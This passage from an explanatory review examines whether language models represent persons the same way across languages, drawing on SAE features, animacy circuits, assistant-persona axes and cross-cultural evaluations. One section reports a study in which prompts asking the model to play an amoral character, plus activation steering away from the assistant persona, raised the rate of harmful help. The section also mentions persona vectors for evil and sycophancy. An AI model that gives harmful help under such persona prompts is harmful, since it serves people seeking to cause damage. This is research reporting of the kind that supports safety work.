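Models also have features that are active in one language and hardly any other. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, found them with a simple score:

score = average strength in one language − average strength in the other languages

Ablating the two highest-scoring features for French made the model much worse at predicting French text but hardly changed its predictions for Japanese. Predictions for Spanish worsened more than those for Japanese at some layers, where one of the two features was also among the top features for Spanish. Features like these respond to context as well as to words. When a sentence began in Spanish and ended with a French or Korean noun, the Spanish feature was more active on that noun than when the noun stood alone.

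Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, compared 15 languages in Llama 3.2 1B. They identified 540 features, out of two million, that were each specific to one language. Most of these were in the middle and late layers, while features shared by at least nine languages were mostly in the early and middle layers. A model could therefore process a sentence about a person with shared features at first, and with more language-specific ones when it generates words.

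The method could not have found most language-specific concepts, so the figure of 540 is weak evidence that they are extremely rare. To qualify, a feature had to be active on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the example texts in a language. A feature for French as a whole can meet this condition, but a feature for the Akan use of *onnye nipa* ("he is not a person") as a moral criticism could not, because few sentences contain the phrase. Deng and colleagues also averaged each feature's strength over all the text, which favours features that are active often.

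### Can researchers rely on the dictionary?

An SAE's dictionary depends partly on chance, though most of these studies assume that it contains the model's real features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same model and the same text, changing only the random numbers that training starts from. They matched each feature to its nearest counterpart in the other dictionary and counted it as shared if the two directions were similar enough. Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, shared only 30% of them.

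Some unshared features are meaningful. In a smaller pair of SAEs, with about 33,000 features each, one SAE had a feature that responded to abbreviated country names in citations from the United States Supreme Court. The feature's label predicted fairly well when it would be active, but the other SAE had no close counterpart. Likewise, one SAE might have a single feature for persons, while another trained on the same activations has separate features for adults, infants and companies. A researcher with only the first SAE might conclude that the model has a unified concept of a person.

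The features an SAE learns also depend on how much text it is trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs with a reference version trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE, only 2% of the features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. The SAEs reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference long before their features matched it. In one loosely matched pair, one feature responded to medical topics and the other to mathematics and code. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that another SAE would learn the same "person" feature.

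Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues give the best reply to this worry in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, an older and smaller model, and estimated that about half of the features appeared in at least 95% of the runs and about a tenth in 5% or fewer. Removing stable features damaged the model's predictions far more than removing unstable ones, many of which responded to word fragments or punctuation.

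The unstable features also lay in regions of the activation space that were much the same from run to run. SAEs may divide one region into different features on different runs, much as two people can describe the same street map with different axes. Researchers should therefore compare the whole group of directions for persons rather than just one feature from each dictionary.

This reply works better for common features than for rare ones. Unstable features were active less than half as often as stable ones, and about 8% of features were still unstable after training on 10 billion tokens. Texts that describe rivers or ancestors as persons make up a small part of most training data, so the features for these cases may be among the least stable.

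Labels can also mislead, because researchers often base them on the passages where a feature is most active. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a response to the 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, gives the example of a feature Anthropic named after the Golden Gate Bridge. The strongest examples are about the bridge, but by a rough estimate they make up less than 10% of the text where the feature is active. One reader replied that strong activity matters more, since removing weak activity changes a model's predictions less.

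The reply is reasonable for a feature about a bridge, but weak activity may be the most important part of a feature for persons. Its strongest examples would probably describe ordinary adults, whom almost everyone considers persons. Companies, newborns and bears might activate it only slightly. A label based on the strongest examples would then be "person" in every language, even if the feature responded differently to bears in each.

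Automatic labelling would not detect this, and it can produce convincing labels even when there is nothing to find. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, and the labels could still score well, although few of the features reappeared across runs.

### What would a shared "person" feature have to do?

A feature, or a stable group of features, represents the same conception of a person in every language only if it has the same causes and effects in each language and leads the model to the same judgments about disputed cases.

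The feature has the same causes in each language only if it responds to the same beings. Researchers should test it at every level of activity, using sentences that speakers wrote in their own languages. The tests should include cases that distinguish the concept of a person from those of a human and an agent, such as companies, newborns and dogs. If the feature is strongly active on companies in English but not in Korean, it fails the test, even if it responds to ordinary adults in both languages. The result should also hold when researchers retrain the SAE or change the script.

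Effects need experiments. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, recommends checking whether a matched feature keeps its predicted effect across languages, since similar directions do not establish this. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) offers three definitions that researchers could adapt from reasoning to persons:

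- The feature is *sufficient* if strengthening it on a sentence about a statue makes the model write that nobody may harm the statue without its consent.
- It is *necessary* if suppressing it on a sentence about a woman makes the model stop drawing such conclusions about her.
- It is *specific* if changing random features by the same amount does neither.

The size of the effect matters as well. If strengthening a feature found in French makes the model 20 percentage points more likely to object to harm in French, but only 5 points more likely in Korean, the feature's effect is a quarter as large in Korean. Researchers would also have to change a feature at several places in the text before concluding that it has no effect. Qian and Scherrer found that a few SAE features almost completely captured the difference between closely related languages, such as Swedish and Norwegian, but changing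 those features at the last token rarely switched the output language.

A shared feature has the same function in every language only if the model's verdicts agree across languages on beings whose standing people dispute, such as foetuses, rivers and ancestors, and depend on the feature in each language. Suppose that a model writes in both English and Ojibwa that a hunter should apologise to a bear. If suppressing the feature removes the apology in Ojibwa but not in English, the model has reached the same verdict in two different ways. It might have copied the English apology from an anthropology book.

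A feature could have the same effects in every language for ordinary adults but different effects for bears. The model would then have something like a shared concept of a person, with a different conception in each language. If even the effects for ordinary adults differed, the feature would be closer to a marker for words that translators pair with "person". None of the studies above applied these tests to persons. A model that passed all of them would have the same conception of a person in every language, though that conception might be the English one.

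## What has been found about persons, humans and agents inside models?

A limited search found no study that looked for features for persons, minds or moral standing in more than one language. So nobody seems to have directly tested whether language models share a representation of persons across languages. The closest research is about animacy (the distinction between humans, animals and things), the "assistant" character that a chatbot plays, and whether models can infer what people believe. Each topic covers only part of what "person" means, and most of the animacy research used only English.

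### Objects that behave like people

In 2006, Mante Nieuwland and Jos van Berkum played listeners Dutch stories in which objects act like people. In one, a nurse comforts an oar that has been in a boating accident. The oar cries, complains of a headache and takes aspirin. The researchers measured the N400, a brain response that is stronger for words that don't fit their context. The response to "oar" was strong at first, but by the third mention it was no stronger than the response to "sailor" in the same story.

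Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2023), in *When Language Models Fall in Love*, repeated this with ten language models, using English translations of the stories. Instead of a brain response, they measured surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ (probability of the word, given the text before it)

A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10. "Oar" had a much higher surprisal than "sailor" at the first mention, but the gap had almost closed by the third. It closed completely only in the largest models, as it had in the human listeners.

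A model could get this result just by repeating a word it has already seen. Another experiment used stories such as one in which a girl sits next to a diamond who likes singing and eating erasers. The story then calls the diamond either "foolish" or "valuable". In over 90% of the stories, the large models gave a higher probability to the adjective that suits a character, such as "foolish". Without the story, they gave a higher probability to adjectives like "valuable".

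Even then, "foolish" might be likely after any story about singing and eating erasers, whoever it is about. Hanna and colleagues therefore reduced the context to one verb, as in "The chair spoke and began to". They compared each model's next-word predictions after this with those after "The chair began to" and after human versions such as "The woman began to". In every model, adding the verb moved the predictions towards the human version. After "The kilt commented and started to", the most likely next word was "walk", though after "The telephone sighed and began to" it was still "ring". Verbs for mental activity had a slightly larger effect than verbs for physical activity.

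An old Ojibwa man told Hallowell that only some stones were alive. A model that predicts "foolish" for one diamond and "valuable" for diamonds in general also distinguishes an individual from its kind, at least in its choice of words. But the experiments don't test moral standing, since a model could write that the oar took some aspirin and still not describe burning it as wrong.

Hanna and colleagues got comparable results in Dutch, but they acknowledge that their experiments don't show how the models do it, so the mechanism could differ between the two languages.

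Ranaldi, Pucci and Zanzotto (2024), in *Animate, or Inanimate, That is the Question for Large Language Models*, gave similar stories to GPT-4 and other chat models and asked them to rate their surprise from 0 to 30. The ratings followed the human pattern, but a model's rating of its own surprise may have little to do with the probabilities it computed.

Both studies also used BLiMP, a set of paired English sentences, and the best models came close to human scores or exceeded them. Researchers use the word "animacy" loosely, as some of the pairs show. In one pair, "Galileo is concealed by the woman" is marked correct and "Galileo is concealed by the horse" is marked wrong. In another, the sentence marked wrong has a mouse noticing a glove. Horses and mice are alive, and a mouse can notice a glove, so the models score well on these pairs by preferring humans to other animals.

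### A circuit for choosing engineers over storms

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) looked for the connections inside models that produce this distinction. After "The bridge was inspected by the", a reader expects a word like "engineer", and after "The bridge was flooded by the", a word like "storm". The researchers made 20,000 pairs of English openings that, like these, differ only in the verb. They removed implausible pairs, then pairs whose noun or verb was more than one token in any of the four models studied (GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B). This left 9,532 pairs.

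No single word is the right continuation, so they compared two lists of between 400 and 450 nouns each. One contained words for persons, such as "farmer" and "detective", and the other contained words for objects, substances and events:

preference = average logit of the person nouns − average logit of the other nouns

A model succeeded on a pair if its preference was above zero after "inspected" and below zero after "flooded". The models succeeded on 45% to 50% of the pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers studied only the successes, so their results show how the models make the distinction when they get it right.

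They scored each connection between components using much the same approximation that Brinkmann and colleagues had used for features, then kept the highest-scoring ones. To test this circuit, they ran the model on the "flooded" sentence while copying in the activity of the circuit's connections from the "inspected" sentence. Faithfulness is the share of the difference between the two sentences that this restores:

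faithfulness = (preference after copying − preference for "flooded") / (preference for "inspected" − preference for "flooded")

Suppose the preference is 2 for "inspected" and −1 for "flooded", a difference of 3. If copying raises the −1 to 1.55, the circuit has restored 2.55 of that difference, which is a faithfulness of 85%.

Punzo and colleagues chose the smallest circuit that reached 85% faithfulness. In Qwen 3, this circuit contained 1.74% of the model's connections, while those in the other three models contained 7% to 13%. Random sets of connections of the same size restored almost nothing. Ablating the 20 most important connections reduced faithfulness to below 10% in every model. In Qwen 3, it fell to 1.5%, while the most damaging other set of 20 they tried left it at 58%.

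This is good evidence that the models have a mechanism for the task, but the task is narrow. The difference between "inspected" and "flooded" is already visible in the models' activity at the verb before the first layer has processed it, and later layers turn this difference into a preference for one kind of noun. The circuit helps predict what kind of thing inspects a bridge, but the experiment doesn't show that the models would use it to decide what kind of being a text has already described.

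The nouns also can't separate the meanings of "person". The researchers accepted a word as animate only if all its dictionary senses as a noun referred to persons. They excluded words for groups, such as "committee", from both lists, even though a committee can act, for example by inspecting a bridge. Every noun on the animate list, such as "farmer" or "detective", refers to someone who is a human being, an agent and a person, so the circuit could be responding to any of the three.

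### Would the circuit work in French?

Punzo and colleagues also tested whether their circuits worked on other English material. They changed the sentences, using openings such as "Amanda was respected by some", or changed the possible answers from common nouns to names, or did both. The table gives the accuracy of the original circuit:

| Model | New sentences | Names as answers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
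| GPT-2 Small | 95% | 69% | 5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70% | 83% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91% | 89% | 17% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 33% | 79% | 52% |

The circuits mostly still worked when one thing changed, but the accuracy of Qwen 3's circuit fell to 33% when only the sentences changed, possibly because the circuit was so small. When both changed, the circuits mostly failed, although the complete models still got 84% to 94% right. Other parts of the models must therefore have contributed to the correct answers.

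None of this can show whether languages share the mechanism, because all the sentences were English. A multilingual model might complete *Le pont a été inspecté par* ("The bridge was inspected by") with the same connections or with different ones. A researcher could test the English circuit on French sentences, but would need to compare any fall in accuracy with the fall between different kinds of English sentences. Llama's circuit dropped to 17% on another kind of English sentence, so a score of 17% in French would not be evidence that French speakers have a different idea of who acts.

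Some languages would need a different test. In Korean, the noun for whoever or whatever acts usually comes before the verb, so a model would have to predict "engineer" or "storm" before reaching "inspected" or "flooded".

The nearest multilingual evidence on animacy from inside a model comes from *Deep Subjecthood* (2021). It studied Google's 2018 model multilingual BERT, using classifiers that distinguish subjects from objects, such as the dog from the ball in "The dog chased the ball". Classifiers trained on one language also worked on others, and they were more likely to label a noun as a subject if it was animate. They did not clearly label the lawyer as subject or object in "The lawyer was chased by a cat", where the lawyer is the grammatical subject but doesn't do the chasing.

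So a classifier trained on one language learned a mixture of grammar and meaning that carried over to the others. This suggests that the model represented animate nouns in a partly similar way across languages. The evidence is mostly about agents, though, because a classifier can learn that animate nouns tend to name the one who acts, as Gregorio and colleagues found in human grammars, without learning anything about moral standing. And as in Brinkmann and colleagues' study, the classifiers might rely on information that the model doesn't use.

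In *Embedding derived animacy rankings offer insights into the sources of grammatical animacy*, Li (2025) ranked humans, animals, objects and pronouns by animacy using word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words without any context. The rankings approximated human judgements well. This method could be more useful for disputed cases than a yes-or-no classifier, because a ranking can place "company" between "farmer" and "brick" instead of putting it on one side. But a single position for "thunder" would hide the difference between ordinary thunder and the thunder that the old Ojibwa man heard speak.

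### The assistant in 31 languages

Research on the assistant character covers far more languages. Developers train a chatbot to write as this character, a helpful assistant. *Persona vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) identified directions for the character's traits, such as evil and sycophancy. Christina Lu and colleagues later found a direction, the Assistant Axis, that separates the assistant from other characters a model can play, but they studied it only in English.

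Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, calculated this axis separately for 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. The model answered 50 questions as itself, then again while playing 30 roles, including a parent, a prisoner, a shaman, an angel and an alien. Another model judged whether it had stayed in character, and the researchers kept only the answers in which it fully had. For each language, they then calculated

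axis = average activation as the assistant − average activation in the other roles

and compared the result with the English axis using cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

This is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Two separate runs in English gave 0.969, so even two directions from the same language don't match perfectly.

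| Axis compared with English | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| A second English run | 0.97 |
| Spanish (the closest) | 0.91 |
| Average of 11 languages with the most web text | 0.85 |
| Average of 10 languages with a medium amount | 0.78 |
| Average of 9 languages with the least | 0.58 |
| Swahili (the furthest) | 0.38 |

Similarity to English rose with a language's share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages (rank correlation 0.77). The pattern was about as strong in Gemma 2 27B and weaker in Llama 3.3 70B. Chinese was an exception. Its axis had a similarity to English of only 0.62, even though Chinese has plenty of web text and Qwen's developer is Chinese. The Chinese axis was also the longest of the 31, so the assistant and the other roles were furthest apart in that language. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese assistant may include an element of rule-following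 that the English one lacks, but they didn't test this.

Some of the differences may come from the method. GPT-5.6 Sol translated the roles and questions, and no native speakers checked the translations. The model also stayed fully in character in 82% of its answers in the languages with the most web text, but in only 38% in those with the least. Recalculating the axes using all the answers gave almost the same correlation. Two separate Swahili runs agreed at 0.89, so random variation can't explain most of the distance between Swahili and English. Splitting words into small fragments explains part of the pattern.

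### Do the differences change what the model does?

Yoo and colleagues tested the effects of the axes with harmful requests in nine languages. Each request came with an instruction to play an amoral character. Without intervention, the model gave clear and useful help in 51% of its answers. Pushing its activations towards the assistant lowered this to as little as 23%, and pushing them the other way raised it to as much as 58%.

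Pushing away from the assistant along each language's own axis produced 2.1 percentage points more harmful help than pushing along the English axis, a noticeable part of a fairly small effect. Pushing towards the assistant had a much larger overall effect, but the two axes differed clearly only at the weakest setting, by 1.8 points. The English axis therefore had most of the effect of the other languages' own axes, even though their directions often differed considerably. Comparing only the directions would have suggested a bigger difference in behaviour.

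Juann Kim and Minku Kang found in 2026 that how well a character trait transfers can also depend on the source language. According to Yoo and colleagues, their "evil" vectors transferred better from languages with a lot of text to languages with little than the reverse. As with Schut and colleagues' English steering vectors, the reason could be that a model represents evil more clearly in a language it handles well.

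### One character is not the concept of a person

The assistant is a single character, and speakers of different languages can imagine a character differently while agreeing about what a person is. French and English readers might imagine Sherlock Holmes differently because they have read different versions of the stories, but they would agree that he is a person in them. The differences between the assistant axes therefore don't show that Swahili and English speakers have different conceptions of a person, and identical axes wouldn't have shown that they share one.

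The amount and kind of training in each language probably also affect the assistant. Yoo and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no access to Qwen's training data.

The axis seems to have at least as much to do with style as with what kind of being is speaking, even though one end is an AI assistant and the other is a group that includes a parent, a soldier and a prisoner. Yoo and colleagues used a method that finds the words a direction makes a model more likely to write. In most languages, the best match for the assistant's end was "recommendations" or "policies". The other end was closest to Chinese words such as those for "eternal" and "ancient", and to German words from erotic writing. SAE features showed a similar contrast, with explanatory writing at the assistant's end and poetic language at the other.

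One of the SAE features concerns persons in the grammatical sense. Its label describes pronouns and possessives that refer to people or groups, such as "I", "they" and "our". In 17 of the 31 languages, it was among the ten features closest to the assistant's end of the axis. If the axis ran from machines to persons, we would expect this feature at the other end. The label is uncertain outside English, because a program wrote it from passages in a mainly English collection.

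### What does a model infer about other minds?

On many accounts, a person must have a mind, so theory of mind, the ability to infer what someone believes, wants or intends, is also relevant. In a standard test, someone puts an object in a box and leaves the room, and then someone else moves it. The test-taker must say where the first person will look for the object. The right answer is the box, because the first person doesn't know that the object has moved.

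Chan, Yim and colleagues (2025), in *XToM*, compiled 15,115 questions based on stories like this and on dialogues, in English, Chinese, German, French and Japanese, and tested ten models, including DeepSeek R1. The models understood all five languages well, but their performance on questions about mental states varied between languages. In one example, the models answered a question about the facts of a story correctly in every language, but their answers about what a character believed differed between languages.

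The test measured only answers, so the differences could come from anywhere in the model, including an error in the last few layers like the one that turned Ottawa into Toronto. The model also didn't have to decide who has a mind. To avoid possible bias from English names, Chan and colleagues replaced the names with "Person" and a number, using one fixed translation of "Person" in each language, so the characters were already labelled as persons before the model answered any questions about them. *Jev-ToM* (2026), a later evaluation, discusses this result but made its own comparison only in English.

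Studies of how people judge minds suggest how to look for features that represent minds inside models. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) describes earlier evidence that people judge minds on two scales. *Agency* covers abilities such as planning, remembering and self-control, and *experience* covers feelings such as pain, fear and joy. People rate a typical human high on both, a dog high on experience but low on agency, and a robot moderate on agency but low on experience.

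A model might likewise have one set of features for agency and another for experience. Either set could look like features for persons in text about ordinary adults, who have both. Text about newborns, who feel pain but don't plan, and about companies, which make plans without feeling anything, would help tell the two sets apart. Researchers could also give a model the questions that Kara Weisman and colleagues asked people in five countries, in the local languages, and check whether its features group hunger, memory and love as people in each country do.

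### Easy contrasts can make languages look alike

A test with only clear cases could easily make a model's idea of a person look more uniform than it is. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) found this problem with harmfulness. It took a classifier trained on English to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones by the model's activations, and applied it to other languages. The harmless prompts were either easy to tell apart from harmful ones or deliberately hard. The scores below, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, give the chance that the classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5:

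| Language | Easy contrast | Hard contrast |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Mandarin | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Telugu | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.56 |

All five languages seem to share one representation of harm on the easy prompts, but on the hard ones the English classifier was barely better than guessing in Amharic. The average fall for languages with little text was 0.28 in this model and 0.25 in Aya-Expanse-8B. Testing only the easy prompts would have missed this fall. The model may just be worse at Amharic, so the fall doesn't show that Amharic speakers have a different idea of harm.

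A classifier trained on English to recognize persons could probably distinguish a surgeon from a brick in almost any language. It would be harder to distinguish a newborn from a doll, a company from its office building, or a grandfather who speaks through a thunderstorm from the thunderstorm itself. Researchers could start with published SAEs, like the one for Qwen3-32B that Yoo and colleagues used, and check how features with labels such as "people" respond to these cases in several languages.

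## Do models describe persons differently in different languages, and what does that show?

Researchers can also ask a model the same question in two languages and compare the answers. This doesn't show which features the model used, but it works even on commercial models whose activations outsiders can't see. It also covers parts of the concept of a person that studies of features have mostly left out, such as views about how separate people are from each other, why they act as they do and what they owe their families.

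In several studies, models' answers change with the language, which might seem to rule out a single concept of a person. But the changes are often slight, and not always in the direction cultural psychologists would expect.

### Circles for self and other

In *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT measures from cultural psychology in Chinese and English. Some measured whether someone thinks of the self as independent of other people or as part of a web of relationships (social orientation). Others measured whether someone focuses on single objects or on the whole context (cognitive style). GPT's answers were more interdependent and more holistic in Chinese than in English, and so were those of ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. In an announcement by his business school (MIT Sloan, 2025), Lu concluded that generative AI "is not culturally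 neutral".

In one direct measure of the self, the respondent sees pairs of circles, one circle for the self and one for other people, and picks the pair whose overlap best represents how the two relate. Circles that barely touch would fit the bounded individual in Geertz's account of the Western conception of the person.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, objected that the study used only two models and between 4 and 12 items per task. They ran their own version on eight models, with 30 to 60 items in each of the four main experiments, and no experiment showed an overall effect of prompt language. DeepSeek and Qwen models gave somewhat different answers in Chinese to questions about collective values, but the other six models did not. Only ERNIE chose different circles in the two languages.

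Sun and Wang did not replicate the study exactly. They wrote new items because Lu and colleagues had not released theirs, and they asked the models to justify each answer, which could have made the answers more uniform. In the experiment on why people act as they do, they told the models, in both languages, to answer as an average Chinese person, which would hide much of any effect of language. Their failure to find an effect is therefore weaker evidence than one might expect from the number of models tested. Still, if a model had a stable conception of the self for each language, that conception shouldn't disappear when the wording changes or a newer version of the model is used.

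Sun and Wang also argue that a questionnaire about the self makes little sense for a system that has no self. This is a good objection to saying that a model has a "social orientation". It matters less for the concept of a person, because a model with no self could still write about people as more or less separate from each other.

### Seagull, sky, dog

In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's answers depend more on its country of origin or on the language of the prompt. They gave American and Chinese models eight tasks, 100 times in each language. GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 did the tasks that required written answers.

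In one task, the models read about an employee who was always late and rated ten possible reasons from 1 to 7. Psychologists have found that North Americans tend to blame the individual more than East Asians do. The models' average rating for individual reasons was 4.74 in English and 4.68 in Chinese. For collective reasons, it was 2.93 in English and 3.05 in Chinese. Both differences match the human pattern, and Hu and colleagues report their size as Cohen's *d*:

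d = difference between the averages / standard deviation of the answers

The values of *d* are 0.23 and 0.34, which psychologists would call small but real effects. These figures may overstate the effects, because repeated answers from the same model vary little, and a small standard deviation makes *d* larger. Ratings for individual reasons shifted by 0.06 points on a seven-point scale. That shift came from ERNIE, since GPT-4o's ratings for those reasons did not change significantly.

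In another task, the models chose which two of three things belong together. For example, a seagull can be paired with the sky, because gulls fly in it, or with a dog, because both are animals. East Asians more often pair things by relationship, as in the first pairing. The models' average score for choosing relationships was 7.10 in Chinese and 7.04 in English. Hu and colleagues suggest that the models' internal relations between such terms are stable across languages.

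The separate results for each model don't support this. ERNIE scored 5.30 in Chinese and 6.78 in English. The combined averages imply that GPT-4o scored about 8.90 in Chinese and 7.30 in English. Both models' scores therefore changed considerably with the language. GPT-4o's scores changed in the same direction as people's and ERNIE's in the opposite direction, so the changes cancelled out in the averages.

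The models also had to imagine being a person and rate how often they would ideally like to have each of 39 feelings. Americans typically want more excitement and less calm than Chinese people do, but the models rated both kinds of feeling higher in English. ERNIE gave calm feelings the top rating in every English run. Hu and colleagues think that training to be a cheerful, helpful assistant overrode whatever the models had learned about culture. If so, some differences between languages may come from the assistant character, which varies by language, rather than from a conception of persons.

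### Advice for an eldest child

Many people ask chatbots about their families, so advice may be a better test than a questionnaire. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten dilemmas. In one, an eldest child whose ageing parents need support has a job offer abroad. In another, a family is pressing someone to accept an arranged marriage. Two other models scored the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

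The clearest test of language's effect kept a sentence such as "I am from India" in every prompt and changed only the language. Using the local language lowered Claude's score by 0.144 and raised Gemini's by 0.139. GPT-5.4's score rose by 0.094, which was not statistically significant. The three models' average score was 3.74 in the local languages and 3.71 in English.

If models learned a particular conception of persons from Hindi or Korean text and used it when writing in that language, they should have moved in the same direction. Their opposite movements could come from differences in how the companies trained them, or from chance. With three models tested, a cautious threshold for the p-value is about 0.0167. Claude's was borderline at 0.017, and Gemini's was 0.034. The prompts were also machine-translated, and the two scoring models agreed only moderately (correlation 0.575).

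A larger difference was that the models' advice was, on average, 0.76 points more individualist than World Values Survey answers from the same countries. The gap was widest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. Japan was the exception, with advice 0.43 points more collectivist than the survey answers. Jeripity Venkata suggests that the models had learned an old stereotype of Japan still found in English-language media. This would fit the English-dominance hypothesis, as long as "the English conception" includes English speakers' ideas about other people. The comparison is rough, however, because it uses survey questions about divorce to judge advice on arranged marriage.

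The way a model portrays Korean speakers can also differ from how it writes in Korean. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, gave eight models 600 online forum questions about everyday problems with other people. The models answered either in one of 12 non-English languages or in English while playing a native speaker of that language.

One question was about a boyfriend who answers every complaint with "I didn't mean to". GPT-5.5's Korean answer included the hope that he wouldn't hear the feedback as an attack. When it played a Korean speaker in English, it told him to acknowledge the harm instead of defending himself. The role-play also led the models to recommend confrontation more often when they had to choose between types of action. So a researcher who asks a model in English how Koreans think about persons may learn little about how it treats persons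 in Korean. Won and Hu add that neither kind of answer is evidence about real Korean speakers.

### Different verdicts, similar reasons

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, asked 13 openly available models to judge moral dilemmas in six languages. Translation could explain some of the differences, so one of their four collections, UniMoral, consists of dilemmas and human judgements gathered separately in each language. The scores below show how well the models matched the majority of people who answered in the same language, with 1 for a perfect match:

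| Language | Match with human judgements |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

If a model took on Hindi speakers' moral views when it switched to Hindi, it should have matched those views much better than this. A model that gives different verdicts in English and Hindi may simply be worse at Hindi.

The reasons models gave for their verdicts varied less. Farid and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to label the ethical theories in explanations from one model, Qwen3.5-27B. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences, was the most common theory in every language except Hindi, where the model appealed more to duty. An expert who labelled 40 of the explanations mostly agreed with Llama. But a model's written reasons may not be what produced its verdict, so these results are weak evidence that Qwen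 used the same moral concepts in each language.

Farid and colleagues also searched the training text of another model, OLMo 2, for passages that matched its explanations. About 97% of the web pages they found for English explanations were in English, and about 89% of those for Chinese explanations were in Chinese. They conclude that similar moral reasoning can develop from different texts in different languages, which would support the convergence hypothesis.

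However, the search matched only identical wording, so it was bound to find mostly Chinese pages for Chinese sentences. Only about 3% of the wording in the English explanations matched anything in the training text, and the figure was similarly low in the other languages. The evidence for similar reasoning also came from a different model (Qwen) than the evidence about sources (OLMo 2).

### Which questions concern persons?

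Few of these tasks concern what a person is, and most concern only how people should behave:

| Task | What it concerns | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Choose circles for self and other | How separate persons are | Lu and colleagues; Sun and Wang |
| Explain someone's behaviour | What makes persons act | Lu and colleagues; Sun and Wang; Hu and colleagues |
| Rate the importance of the group | Values | Lu and colleagues; Sun and Wang |
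| Advise on family, work or friends | Values | Jeripity Venkata; Won and Hu |
| Judge whether an action is permissible | Moral judgement | Farid and colleagues |
| Pair a seagull with the sky or a dog | Categories in general | Hu and colleagues |

None of the tasks was designed to find out which beings are persons. The eldest child, the parents and the late employee are all persons, so a model could give them different advice in every language without any disagreement about whether they are persons. To test this, researchers could take a dilemma about harming a neighbour and replace the neighbour with a bear, a river or a company.

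### How can a shared feature lead to different answers?

A model could use the same feature for persons in English and Korean and still give different advice about ageing parents in each language. The feature might represent the thin concept of a person in both languages, while other features, active mainly in Korean text, connect persons more closely with family roles. The model would then have one concept of a person but a different conception of persons in each language.

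Alternatively, the middle layers may handle the question in much the same way in both languages, and later layers may adapt the answer to where the language's speakers live. Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, use the emergency phone number to show why models need to adapt some answers. A model should give the same answer in every language when asked how much of the human body is water, but it shouldn't tell every user to call 911.

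They studied Gemma 3 12B, a model with 48 layers, in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. One test covered academic facts that are the same everywhere, and another covered local knowledge. To push the model towards local answers, they made a steering vector from pairs of questions with and without a phrase such as "in Greece":

local vector = average of (activation with the place − activation without it)

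They similarly made an English vector by subtracting the activations for questions in other languages from those for the English versions. Adding it helped most with academic facts at layer 20, while adding the local vector helped most with local knowledge at layer 28. So a model may use shared facts first and then adapt the answer to a place.

Another of their results complicates this explanation. For academic questions, training to make the languages more alike brought their activations together by the middle layers. For questions about local knowledge, the activations were still mostly separate there and began to come together only in later layers. If a model represents persons more like local customs than like chemistry, the sharing found for lemons and plurals may not extend to persons. However, this result comes from projections that reduce each activation to a few dimensions, which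 may hide some of what the languages share.

Activation patching could help separate the two explanations. A researcher would copy middle-layer activity from a Korean question about ageing parents into the English version, then do the same with activity from an unrelated Korean question. If both made the advice more like the Korean advice, a signal that the text is Korean would be enough to cause the shift, and later layers would probably be adapting the answer. If only activity from the matching question had this effect, the middle layers would already contain different information about parents and children in the two languages.

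### Alignment and cultural erasure

Developers often use cross-lingual alignment to make a model's representations of different languages more similar, so that it can use what it learned in English when it answers in Korean. This can also remove differences that ought to remain, a loss that Han and colleagues call "cultural erasure".

They compared four methods, all of which reduced average accuracy on local knowledge. Training the model to give a sentence and its translation similar activations in a middle layer raised accuracy on academic facts the most, by 2.3 percentage points. Training it to prefer answers in the language of the question raised accuracy on academic facts by 1.9 points but lowered accuracy on local knowledge by 3.4 points, the largest loss of the four. Training on translated instructions lowered accuracy on local knowledge the least, and adding the English vector raised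 accuracy on academic facts by only 0.3 points. Under the three methods that retrained the model, it also became more likely to choose American or British answers to questions in other languages as training progressed.

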